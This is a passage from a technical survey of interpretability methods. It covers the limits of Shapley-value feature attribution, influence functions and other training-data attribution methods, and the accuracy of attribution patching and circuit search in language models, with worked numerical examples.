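People often use Shapley values to predict how a model would respond to a change, for example whether a higher income would raise an applicant's chance of a loan. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022; journal version 2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that the values can be useless for this purpose. Their result covers every attribution method that is *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its scores add up to the model's output minus its average output over a baseline distribution. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's slope along a path from a baseline to the input.

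The core of the proof is easy to see with a single feature. Completeness then leaves only one possible score, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)]$. Suppose that the output is 0 at the input in question and rises there with slope 1. By reshaping the curve far away from that input, one can make the average output −1, for a score of +1, or make it +1, for a score of −1. Nothing has changed near the input. With more features the same freedom remains, and Bilodeau and colleagues show that any local behaviour can go with any score. Now take a test that uses the score to decide whether the output rises or falls with the feature. Its sensitivity is the probability that it detects a fall when there is one, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports no fall. The theorem is

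$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity},$$

which a coin toss already achieves.

The theorem's two main conditions are that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood of interest and that the class of possible models is rich enough to vary freely there, as neural networks are. It doesn't apply to linear models, where SHAP gives the right answer. More importantly, both probabilities refer to the worst model in the class, so the theorem alone doesn't rule out that Shapley values are informative about most networks that people train.

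Bilodeau and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the problem also occurs outside the worst case. For the simple curves $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution and a suitable baseline, the sign of the score differs from the sign of the slope at $x = 1$ between 25 and 50 per cent of the time. They also trained networks on eight standard data sets and changed individual features by up to a tenth of their range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether an increase would raise the output and at identifying the features that the output was sensitive to. Simpler local methods, such as taking the slope of the output at the input, did better on some tabular data. On images, every method was close to guessing, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the failure there.

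*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one score per feature can fail to describe even very simple functions with one group of correlated features. It also shows that scores for groups of features can succeed where individual scores fail. Group scores may suit images, where a single pixel rarely means anything, but the user still has to choose the groups.

For a sufficiently small change, the auditor can reliably answer the applicant's question from the slope, if the slope exists. For a larger change, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again. The auditor can enter 50 incomes, keep the other 49 features fixed, and see whether any of these incomes turns the refusal into an approval. This takes 50 runs, far fewer than a Shapley estimate, and answers the question for the incomes tried. If the applicant could change any of ten features, each to one of 50 values, there would be $50^{10}$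 combinations, and the auditor could again test only a sample.

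## The effect of removing training data, estimated without retraining

A model's output depends on its training data as well as on the input. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice, its developer may want to know which training documents are responsible. The usual way to make this precise is the *leave-one-out effect*: retrain the model without one example and see how its behaviour changes. Let $\hat\theta$ be the model's parameters after training on all $n$ examples, and $\hat\theta_{-k}$ its parameters after training without example $k$. Let $m$ be any number that one can measure on the trained model, such as its loss on a test question (a penalty that is lower for better predictions). The ideal quantity is

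$$\Delta_k = m(\hat\theta_{-k}) - m(\hat\theta).$$

Computing it for every example takes $n$ further training runs, which is out of the question for a large model.

### The influence function

The influence function estimates $\Delta_k$ from the trained model alone. Frank Hampel introduced it in statistics in 1974, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to deep learning in 2017. The method calculates how the best parameters would change if an example's weight were reduced very slightly, then extrapolates to removing the example altogether.

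Suppose that training minimizes the average loss $J(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$, where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$. Let $\theta(\varepsilon)$ be the value of $\theta$ that minimizes $J(\theta) - \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta)$. Then $\theta(0)$ is the trained model, and $\theta(1/n)$ is the model trained without example $k$, because subtracting $\ell_k/n$ removes that example's term from the sum.

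1. The gradient is zero at a minimum, so $\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) = \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell_k(\theta(\varepsilon))$.
2. Differentiating both sides with respect to $\varepsilon$ at $\varepsilon = 0$ gives $H\,\theta'(0) = \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$. Here $H$ is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of $J$, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction.
3. Hence $\theta'(0) = H^{-1}\nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta)$.
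4. Following this straight line from $\varepsilon = 0$ to $1/n$, and multiplying by the gradient of $m$, gives

$$\Delta_k \approx \frac{1}{n}\,\nabla m(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_k(\hat\theta).$$

The simplest model is a mean. If the data are 1, 2, 3 and 10, and the loss on each number $x_i$ is $\frac12(\theta - x_i)^2$, the average loss is lowest at the mean, $\theta = 4$. The Hessian is 1 and the gradient for the number 10 is $4 - 10 = -6$. With four data points, the influence estimate of the change in $\theta$ from removing 10 is therefore $-6/4 = -1.5$. The actual change is $2 - 4 = -2$, since the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2.

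The estimate falls short because it uses the curvature of the full data set. Without the 10, three quarters of that curvature remains, and dividing the estimate of $-1.5$ by $3/4$ gives the real change, $-2$. When one number is removed from a mean of $n$ numbers, the estimate is $(n-1)/n$ of the real change, so with 1,000 numbers the error is 0.1 per cent. Removing a group increases the error. The estimates for removing 3 and 10 add up to $-1.25$, but removing both changes the mean by $-2.5$.

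The error often has the same direction in more realistic models. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) reports that influence functions tend to underestimate the effect of removals even in logistic regression, a simple classifier, especially when there are about as many parameters as examples, or more.

Neural networks add two problems. The Hessian $H$ of a network with a million parameters has $10^{12}$ entries, too many to invert directly. It may also have no inverse, or the loss may curve downwards in some directions, because training rarely ends at an isolated minimum. Practitioners therefore replace $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is a simplified Hessian with no negative curvature and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called the damping. They then approximate the inverse. A common method, K-FAC, builds it from much smaller matrices for each layer, and EK-FAC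 refines K-FAC.

### The quantity that influence functions track in neural networks

By 2020 researchers had found that influence estimates often disagreed with actual retraining in neural networks, and some called the method fragile. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the disagreement into five parts:

1. The *warm-start gap*: retraining from random parameters may end at a different minimum from continuing at the trained ones.
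2. The *proximity gap*: damping acts as a penalty for moving away from the trained parameters, and ordinary retraining has no such penalty.
3. The *non-convergence gap*: most training stops early, so further training without the example also finishes the job on all the other examples.
4. The *linearisation error*: the estimate follows a straight line where the true response is curved. This is the whole error in the example of the mean.
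5. The *solver error*: the inverse is only approximate.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" divides the difference between influence-function estimates and actual retraining into five parts: the warm-start gap, the proximity gap, the non-convergence gap, linearization error and solver error. The researchers trained networks for tasks from regression to language modelling, removed 20 random training examples from each, one at a time, and measured how much each part changed the network's outputs. All five parts were small in logistic regression. In the neural networks, the first three accounted for most of the difference, and the non-convergence gap was the largest in a two-layer language model.

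The first three are differences between one well-defined question and another, so Bae and colleagues wrote down the question that remains when they are set aside. They call its answer the *proximal Bregman response function*, or PBRF. Let $\theta^s$ be the parameters at which training stopped, and $f(\theta, x_i)$ the network's output on example $i$. The PBRF is the $\theta$ that minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_i\big(f(\theta, x_i),\, f(\theta^s, x_i)\big) \;-\; \varepsilon\,\ell_k(\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\lVert\theta - \theta^s\rVert^2,$$

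with $\varepsilon = 1/n$ for a removal. The first term penalises any change in the network's predictions on the training data. $D_i$ is a Bregman divergence, a measure of distance derived from the loss. For squared error it is half the squared difference. For the usual loss of a classifier or language model it is the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. The second term rewards a higher loss on example $k$, and the third keeps the parameters close to where they were. In short, the PBRF describes what happens if the network unlearns one example while changing as little else as possible.

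In the example of the four numbers, suppose training stopped at 5, before reaching the mean of 4, and there is no damping. Continuing to train without the 10 would end at 2, a change of −3, but one unit of that change would have happened even with the 10 included. The PBRF minimises $\frac12(\theta-5)^2 - \frac18(\theta-10)^2$, which gives $\theta = 3.33$, a change of −1.67. The influence estimate is $(5-10)/4 = -1.25$, much closer to the PBRF's −1.67 than to −3.

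Bae and colleagues found the same pattern in networks that recognise handwritten digits. The table gives the rank correlation between the influence estimates and three versions of the effect on test loss. The correlation is 1 if the two rank the examples in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Continued training | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
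| Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, two unrelated rankings would typically have a correlation between about -0.2 and 0.2, so the first column shows no detectable relation to retraining. The correlations in the last column are high for every network except LeNet.

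Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions accurately estimate the PBRF rather than the effect of retraining. That seems right, but whether the PBRF is an adequate substitute depends on the user's question. They show that the PBRF can identify mislabelled examples. An artist who wants to know whether a model would have produced a certain picture without her work is asking about retraining, and no known bound limits how far the PBRF can differ from that result. Raising the damping $\lambda$ brings the influence estimate closer to the PBRF but moves the PBRF away from retraining, so better agreement in the last column can accompany a less accurate answer to the artist's question.

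*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later adopted the new target for language models, explicitly presenting its estimates as approximations of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

### Retraining as a noisy standard

Retraining on the same data with a different random seed gives a different model, because the seed determines the initial parameters and the order of the examples. The leave-one-out effect is therefore not a single number unless we specify how to handle the seed. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023) found in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* that noise from the seed often overwhelms the influence of a single example, and that pairs of training and test examples with a consistent influence are rare.

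Suppose the loss on one question varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.1, and removing a certain document raises the average loss by 0.001. To measure that increase with a standard error of 0.0005, a researcher would need 80,000 training runs with the document and 80,000 without it. Averaging over more questions doesn't remove this noise. As *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out, the errors are correlated because the same retrained model answers every question.

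Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, redefine the ideal to account for this. They compare the whole distribution of $m$ over seeds with and without the example, using the average, the variance, or a distance between the two distributions. These measures can pick out different examples. In a small regression task, the example with the largest effect on the average was not the one with the largest effect on the distribution. Removing the latter mainly made the models disagree more. On handwritten digits, they used influence functions to choose images whose removal would reduce the variance, and retraining confirmed the reduction.

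They also prove a theorem that helps explain why influence functions work in networks with many minima. It concerns the derivative of the final parameters with respect to an example's weight, taken through every step of training. If the step sizes shrink suitably and training settles into a local minimum, then under some further conditions this derivative approaches the influence function, except for a component in directions where the loss is flat. In a test on a data set about the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two reached about 0.9 late in training. The theorem requires long training, and developers of language models usually stop earlier.

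They think the leave-one-out effect is "not broken, just noisy", and they expect low correlations with single retraining runs. This noise may explain part of the first column in the table above, since Bae and colleagues retrained only once per removed example, though from the same initial parameters.

### Differentiating through the whole training run

Another way to deal with the noise is to fix the seed and ask how one particular model would have turned out with different training data. Any measurement on the trained model is then a deterministic function of the examples' weights, and *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the exact derivative of that function. It works backwards from the last training step to the first, using the chain rule at each step to add up how the weight of every example in that batch affected the measurement. *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*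 (2025) supplied the algorithm that makes this possible for models with up to two billion parameters.

To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and computed the linear datamodeling score, which is the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses across subsets. With 1 per cent of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 for a small image network on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For the language model Gemma-2B, fine-tuned on instructions, it scored 0.97, while the earlier methods, including EK-FAC, did no better than guessing. Noise in the retraining can't explain their low scores, because the seed was fixed. However, a method that perfectly predicted the average over seeds could score poorly on this test, so the result doesn't refute Mlodozeniec and colleagues.

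Even an exact derivative gives only a straight-line prediction. When 10 is removed from 1, 2, 3 and 10, the derivative predicts that the mean will change by −1.5, but it changes by −2. A rank correlation can't reveal this kind of error. When any two of the four numbers are removed, the estimate is half the real change, yet the estimates rank all six pairs perfectly. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore also plotted the losses. MAGIC's predictions were about the right size, while those of earlier methods were off by at least an order of magnitude. MAGIC's scores fell as the share of data removed grew to 20 per cent.

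MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the weights changes the derivative only a little. Many standard training recipes are not smooth. Starting from a partly trained model often fixes this, but the method then leaves out the effect of data used before that point. Each test question takes three to five times as much compute as training the model.

In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 500 test questions and 300 retrained models for each share of data removed. On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.91 with 1 per cent of the data removed and 0.78 with 5 per cent. For a language model with 92 million parameters, fine-tuned on 2,048 passages from children's stories, it was above 0.99 in both cases. They then tried to reduce computation by passing weighted combinations of questions through the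 backward calculation. With 1 per cent removed and 100 passes instead of 500, SPELL, their best method for this, scored 0.45 on the images and 0.55 on the stories.

Their other method, MAGE, reproduced the full table of influences on CIFAR-10 with a relative error of 16 per cent, against 78 per cent for SPELL. Yet MAGE's score was lower, at 0.34. A few questions with very large influences account for most of the total error, while the score weights every question equally, so an estimate can have a low total error and still be poor for most questions.

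### Groups of examples and Shapley values

All these methods predict the effect of removing a group of examples by adding up the effects of removing each one. Gunn (2026) objects in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that this may fail in the case that matters, when someone removes many closely related examples. Suppose two documents state the same fact and either is enough for the model to learn it. Removing only one changes nothing, so the leave-one-out effects add up to zero, but removing both prevents the model from learning the fact.

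Gunn's method uses higher derivatives, which can represent such interactions. He proves that its error can be made as small as desired if these derivatives shrink fast enough, a condition he calls stability. For an error of $\varepsilon$, the preparation takes roughly $1/\varepsilon^2$ times as much computation as ordinary training, so an error of 0.01 could take about 10,000 times as much. He has checked stability only on microgpt, a minimal language model.

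Amirata Ghorbani and James Zou proposed in 2019 to apply Shapley's formula to training examples, with $v(S)$ as the performance of a model trained on the subset $S$. Each of the two documents gets a value of 1/2, because each is the first to supply the fact in half of the orders in which the examples can be added. This is a sensible way to divide a payment between two authors, but it doesn't predict the effect of removing one document, because the model would still know the fact from the other.

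Permutation sampling also takes more computation than leave-one-out effects. It trains a new model each time it adds an example, so a single random order of $n$ examples takes $n$ training runs, about as many as all the leave-one-out effects together. Noise from the seed affects every run.

### Checks on language models

*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) observes that researchers have largely developed attribution methods separately from tests of those methods, because exact answers require retraining. Most retraining tests on language models use fine-tuning, where runs are short. For example, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) scores its estimates against 100 fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Each version was trained with half of the data removed, which is a much larger change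 than removing one document.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for sentences that help a model learn a rule of grammar without being instances of it. They trained five models with 67 million parameters on Wikipedia text and used EK-FAC to rank the training sentences by their estimated influence on each of 15 grammatical phenomena. They removed the 60,000 top-ranked indirect sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the text, and retrained from scratch with the same initial parameters and data order. For every phenomenon and every model, accuracy fell further than after removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency, by a median of about 12 percentage points. Removing sentences chosen by a keyword search lowered accuracy less than removing the top-ranked ones. This is good evidence that influence rankings can identify a large group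 of sentences that matters, but the experiment didn't test the predicted size of any effect, or the effect of any single sentence.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, tested influence functions on cases where the cause was known. They trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), and trained others on the same text without the sentences that their filters matched to a given linguistic phenomenon or fact. When only the model trained on the full text learned that phenomenon or fact, they checked whether influence functions ranked the removed sentences highly. Removed sentences made up as much as 86 per cent of the top ten for constructions such as "There are few cars", but at most 35 per cent for facts. For reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself", the share was at most 30 per cent, while a keyword search scored 100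 per cent.

Some of the apparent misses may be real influences. "The boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model with "himself". Removing the sentences about a fact often failed to remove the fact, and accuracy on the facts tested fell by less than four percentage points. Sindlinger and colleagues used only one seed, so they could not measure how much the rankings vary between runs.

The largest language model in any of these retraining tests is Gemma-2B, and that test covered only fine-tuning. Mlodozeniec and colleagues report that researchers have computed influence functions for a 52-billion-parameter language model. At that scale, nobody has measured how closely the estimate for a single pretraining document matches the effect of retraining without it.

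## The effect of changing a model component, estimated from gradients

A researcher can measure the exact effect of one component on one prompt by running the model once more, without the retraining needed to measure the effect of a training document. But models have many components. Gemma-2-9B, a Google language model with 9 billion parameters, has 42 layers of 14,336 neurons each, so testing every neuron on a single prompt takes about 600,000 runs.

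The exact test is called *activation patching*, and it needs two matched prompts. In a common task, indirect object identification (IOI), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A contrasting prompt swaps the names, which changes the right answer. Let $a$ be a component's activation (the value or values it outputs) on the first prompt, and $a+\delta$ its activation on the second. Let $M$ be a score that depends on the model's output, such as the log-probability of "Mary". The researcher runs the model on the first prompt, overwrites $a$ with $a+\delta$, lets the later layers recompute, and records

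$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a).$$

*Attribution patching*, which Neel Nanda introduced in 2023, estimates this effect from the slope of $M$ at $a$:

$$\hat\Delta = \nabla M(a)\cdot\delta.$$

Running the model once on each prompt gives $\delta$ for every component. One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives every slope. The estimates for all 600,000 neurons therefore take about three passes through the model. Like the influence function, attribution patching uses a straight line to approximate a response that may be curved.

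Suppose $M(a) = 1-(1-a)^2$, and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 0. The true effect is $0 - 1 = -1$. The slope is $2(1-a)$, which is 0 at $a=1$, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. The second derivative is −2, so adding the second-order term, $\frac12\cdot(-2)\cdot(-1)^2 = -1$, gives the exact effect. If the patch instead changes $a$ from 0 to 1, the estimate is 2 and the true effect is 1. For the same function, attribution patching can therefore miss an effect or overstate it, depending on which prompt the researcher starts from.

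### Correcting for curvature

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, write the error as a second-order term plus a remainder:

$$\Delta - \hat\Delta = \tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\delta + \Phi, \qquad |\Phi| \le \tfrac{L}{6}\lVert\delta\rVert^3.$$

Here $H$ is the Hessian of the score with respect to the activation, and $L$ limits how fast $H$ can change between $a$ and $a+\delta$. Nobody knows $L$ for a real model. Zhang and Wang estimated it from three points along the line. The resulting "bound" held in 82 per cent of cases in GPT-2 and 95 per cent in Gemma-2-2B, so attribution patching on its own is a proxy.

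The second-order term can be computed without forming the whole matrix $H$. A first backward pass gives the gradient $g$, and a second differentiates the single number $g\cdot\delta$ to give the product $H\delta$. Taking the dot product of this with $\delta$ and halving gives the correction. For Pythia-410M, a language model with 410 million parameters, this took 2.2 seconds per prompt for all components, compared with 0.8 seconds for attribution patching.

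The same term supplies a warning sign. The *reliability score* is the size of the correction relative to the estimate:

$$\tilde R = \frac{|\delta^{\top}H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}.$$

In the example above, the score is infinite for the patch from 1 to 0 and 0.5 for the patch from 0 to 1. A score near zero suggests the straight-line approximation is adequate, and a score near 1 means curvature could change the sign of the effect. Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates from Pythia-410M. A threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were off by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that far off.

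They recommend computing the score for every component and correcting only those above a threshold. This seems to save little, because the numerator of the score is twice the correction, so once a component has a score, its estimate can be corrected with one addition. The score is more useful for deciding which components to test with a slower method, such as an exact run.

### Why a neuron's own curvature is no help

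A neuron applies a fixed function $f$ to its input $z$. Zhang and Wang tried adding $\frac12 f''(z)\delta^2$ to the gradient estimate as a correction. This needs no further passes through the network, because the second derivative of $f$ is known, but the error exceeded 750 per cent, which was worse than with no correction.

The chain rule shows what goes wrong. If the rest of the network turns the neuron's output into the score through some function $g$, then $M(z) = g(f(z))$ and

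$$M''(z) = g'(f(z))\,f''(z) + g''(f(z))\,f'(z)^2.$$

The own-curvature formula leaves out the factor $g'$, so it can make a large correction for a neuron that hardly affects the output. It also leaves out the second term, which is the curvature of everything downstream. If $f(z)=z$ and $g(a)=1-(1-a)^2$, the neuron has no curvature of its own and the second term is the entire error.

In three families of models, the curvature of the whole network was between 2 and 66 times the neuron's own curvature, and the two had a correlation of 0.04. A neuron's own curvature therefore does not even help identify which neurons need correcting. Two earlier methods, AtP\* and GIM, adjust the gradient at particular nonlinear steps, mainly in the attention layers. They reduced the error, but only slightly for neurons. In Pythia-410M, the error for neurons fell from 35 per cent to 34 per cent with AtP\* and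 31 per cent with GIM, compared with 12 per cent with the correction based on $H\delta$.

### Taking several steps

A single second-order correction can overshoot if the patch is large. For example, if $M(a)=a^3$ and the patch changes $a$ from 1 to 0, the true effect is −1. The gradient estimate is −3 and the second-order correction is +3, giving a total of 0. The multi-step method divides the patch into $K$ equal parts, computes a new gradient and correction at the start of each, and adds up the results. Two steps give −0.75 and five give −0.96. The multi-step method is an approximation because the upper bound on its error shrinks in proportion to $1/K^2$, so if $M$ is smooth enough, more computation brings the answer as close to $\Delta$ as desired.

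The table shows results for attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. Each error is an average over the five heads with the largest true effects, expressed as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the factual task, the model completes a statement of fact, and the contrasting prompt has a random token in one position.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One step | Five steps |
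|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (124M) | IOI | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Pythia-410M | IOI | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | IOI | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B | IOI | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | IOI | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-410M | Factual | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Factual | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Factual | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Factual | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 |
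| Gemma-2-9B | Factual | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 |

The task matters much more than the size of the model. On IOI, five steps remove most of the error in every model except Pythia-410M, where a single step more than doubles it. On factual completion, most of the error remains. The effects of the heads in this table are harder to estimate than average. Across all heads, the median error was 4 to 7 per cent before correction and about 1 per cent after one step.

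Something other than curvature may be causing the remaining errors. With Pythia-410M on IOI, taking more than five steps reduced the error only slightly further, although in theory it should keep falling towards zero. Integrated Gradients, applied here to the path from $a$ to $a+\delta$ for one head at a time, should also converge on the exact effect, but its error was 17.3 per cent with 10 steps and 18.5 per cent with 35. On factual completion with Gemma-2-2B, the two methods' errors were within 0.1 percentage points of each other, at about 41 per cent. Zhang and Wang don't explain why neither method gets closer to the exact effect.

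The corrections matter most for heads near the cut-off for inclusion in the circuit. One head in GPT-2 Small, known for detecting repeated names, has a true effect of 0.77 on IOI, the seventh largest of 144. Attribution patching estimates this effect at 0.17, which ranks 27th, and one second-order step raises the estimate to 0.40, which ranks 12th. The step hardly changes the overall ranking of the 144 heads. On another task, in which GPT-2 Small has to name a year later than a given one, the five heads with the largest estimates included 70 per cent of the true top five before correction and 83 per cent after five steps.

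Applying the five-step method to a single head takes ten backward passes, while measuring that head's effect exactly takes one forward pass. Such corrections save time only when one calculation covers many components.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Exact effects can be measured one component at a time, so the obvious alternative to correcting the estimates is to measure the components with the largest estimates and leave the other estimates uncorrected. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, try to do better by finding patterns in the errors. In a small test on GPT-2, four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. On any one prompt, most errors had the same sign. If attribution patching's estimate for a component was wrong on one prompt, it tended to be wrong in the same way on others.

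Their method, Guided-AP, uses these patterns in two ways. The first works within a single prompt:

1. Estimate the effect of every neuron in a layer by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and measure a few from each group exactly.
3. Take the median of the errors in this sample and add it to every estimate that has no exact measurement.
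4. Spend the rest of the budget on exact measurements of the neurons with the largest estimates.

Suppose five unmeasured neurons have errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and −0.1, for a total absolute error of 0.9. Adding 0.2 to each estimate reduces the total to 0.5, even though it makes the last estimate worse.

With 256 exact measurements per layer of Gemma-2-9B, Guided-AP had a lower average error than a baseline that used the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates exactly. The error was 17 per cent lower on IOI, 20 per cent lower on subject-verb agreement and 26 per cent lower on factual completion. On Qwen3-32B, it was 14 to 18 per cent lower. The errors were already small, since the total error on Gemma-2-9B after correction was about 1 per cent of the total effect. Both methods also found nearly all of the ten largest effects. Guided-AP mainly improves the estimates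 for thousands of minor neurons, which matters much more for adding up their effects than for finding the largest ones.

The sample in step 2 has to represent ordinary neurons. Shifting the other neurons' estimates by the median error of the neurons with the largest estimates almost doubled the average error on IOI compared with no shift.

The second use is estimating a component's average effect over many prompts of the same task. The researchers measured the effects of some attention heads exactly on a set of calibration prompts, averaged the error in each head's estimates, and added that average to the head's estimates on new prompts, where they made no exact measurements. For factual completion on Qwen3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 per cent. This is not directly comparable with the 17 to 26 per cent reduction, because the baseline here is uncorrected attribution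 patching, which is much weaker, and the target is an average, in which errors that vary from prompt to prompt cancel. The calibration saves computation overall only after an estimated 500 to 2,700 prompts.

The correction can also increase the error of the averages, which rose by 52 per cent on IOI with Qwen2.5-7B. A correction helps only if it has the same sign as the true average error and is less than twice as large. If the true average error is 0.1, a correction of 0.15 leaves an error of 0.05, but one of 0.25 leaves 0.15. Zhang and colleagues had measured heads on the calibration prompts with the largest estimates, and suspect that the errors on those prompts were not typical.

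### Two backups and a joint effect

Exact individual effects can miss a joint effect here too, as they did with the two documents that state the same fact. Suppose that either of two components is enough to produce the right answer, so that each is a backup for the other:

$$M(a,b) = 1-(1-a)(1-b),$$

with $a=b=1$ on the original prompt. Patching either component to 0 changes nothing, but patching both changes the output by −1. The opposite error is also possible. If the answer requires both components, so that $M=ab$, each has an individual effect of −1, and adding the two gives −2 for a joint effect of −1.

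When the two backups change together, $a=b$ and the formula becomes $1-(1-a)^2$, the function from the start of this section. The gradient therefore misses the joint effect too, and a second-order term again recovers it. This term, $\delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b = -1$, comes from the interaction between the components rather than the curvature of either one. Checking every pair this way would take 10,296 calculations for the heads of GPT-2 Small and more than half a million for those of Llama-3.1-8B, and could still miss a set of three backups.

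Interactions also complicate the fast version of the Hessian correction. To save time, Zhang and Wang describe calculating $H\delta$ for all components at once and reading off each component's share. For the two backups, each share is −1/2, although the exact individual effects are 0. Each backup's Shapley value for the change from 1 to 0 is also −1/2, and this may well be the more informative number, but activation patching measures the individual effects. Zhang and colleagues try a variant that multiplies the components' changes by random signs, so that the interactions cancel on average and only add noise.

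### Searching for circuits

To test whether a group of components forms a circuit, a researcher keeps those components as they are and overwrites all the others, for example with zeros, average activations or activations from the contrasting prompt. If the output stays close to that of the full model, the circuit is *faithful*. If two components back each other up, each is a faithful circuit by itself. Ranking components by their individual effects would put both at the bottom of the list and probably discard both, while a greedy search would remove one and then have to keep the other.

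GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, which gives about $2\times10^{43}$ possible circuits made of heads. Adolfi and colleagues proved that many versions of the search for a circuit are intractable, but they also identified an easier goal. This is a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works and contains at least one component whose removal breaks it. Hadad and colleagues describe a binary search that finds one. It puts the components in a fixed order and tests the network without the first half. If the network still works, the search removes part of the second half as well, and if it doesn't, the search puts some of the first half back. It continues until it finds a single component whose removal breaks the circuit. With 72 components this takes at most seven tests, but the circuit may contain any number of other components that do nothing.

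Stronger guarantees require more tests. A circuit is *locally minimal* if removing any single component breaks it, and *subset-minimal* if removing any group of components does. In the exclusive-or network from the first section, the five-component circuit is locally minimal but not subset-minimal. The circuit with one component that outputs $x_1$ and another that outputs $x_1\oplus x_2$ is subset-minimal, but the smallest circuit has only one component. Repeated greedy passes find a locally minimal circuit, and the number of tests they require grows at most quadratically with the number of components.

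In practice, researchers mostly use methods with no guarantee about size. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, describe several:

- Some methods test each connection between components with its own intervention, or estimate the effect from gradients.
- Others run a greedy search over the connections.
- A third group gives every connection an adjustable gate between 0 and 1 and trains the gates to keep the output right with few connections open. This has worked on a model with 13 billion parameters, but the training may settle on a poor solution.

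The number of connections is a serious obstacle when the components are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations using a much larger set of rarely active features. Two layers with 24,576 features each have about 600 million possible connections between them.

Yin and colleagues' method, CircuitLasso, doesn't intervene on the model. It records activations on many inputs and fits a linear regression that predicts later components from earlier ones, with a penalty that sets most coefficients to zero. On a benchmark of small models with known circuits, it was about as accurate as a leading gradient method and much faster. But the regression finds components that vary together, which can happen because an earlier component drives both. Yin and colleagues therefore describe the result as a map of dependencies and don't claim that it measures the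 effect of each connection.

### Circuits that change with the test

Drawing on earlier studies, *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao et al., 2026) reports that changing how the contrasting prompt is constructed can change which components researchers find for the same behaviour, sometimes unpredictably, and that circuits found with one sentence template don't always work on paraphrases. The paper proposes a method that needs no contrasting prompts. It averages gradients over paraphrases and looks for directions that different examples of a task share. On twelve tasks in two small models, it performed about as well as gradient-based patching or better. Averaging over paraphrases should make the results less sensitive to wording, but they could still be consistently wrong.

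Some of the disagreement may come from redundancy in the model rather than estimation error. If a model contains two backups, one search may return the first and another the second, and both circuits pass the test. Researchers therefore often also require a circuit to be *complete*, roughly meaning that it includes everything the model uses for the task, and *minimal*, meaning that it contains nothing superfluous. A circuit with only one of the backups is faithful but incomplete.

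The formal versions of these requirements also have problems. In *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, Niels and Iván examine the definitions from the study that first described the IOI circuit. They construct a circuit that passes all three tests but contains a smaller circuit that also passes them. They also show that removing components can make an incomplete circuit complete, contrary to what the word "complete" suggests. A circuit that passes these tests may therefore be one of several that do, and the tests don't establish which algorithm it carries out, which is a question for causal abstraction.

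### Proofs instead of samples

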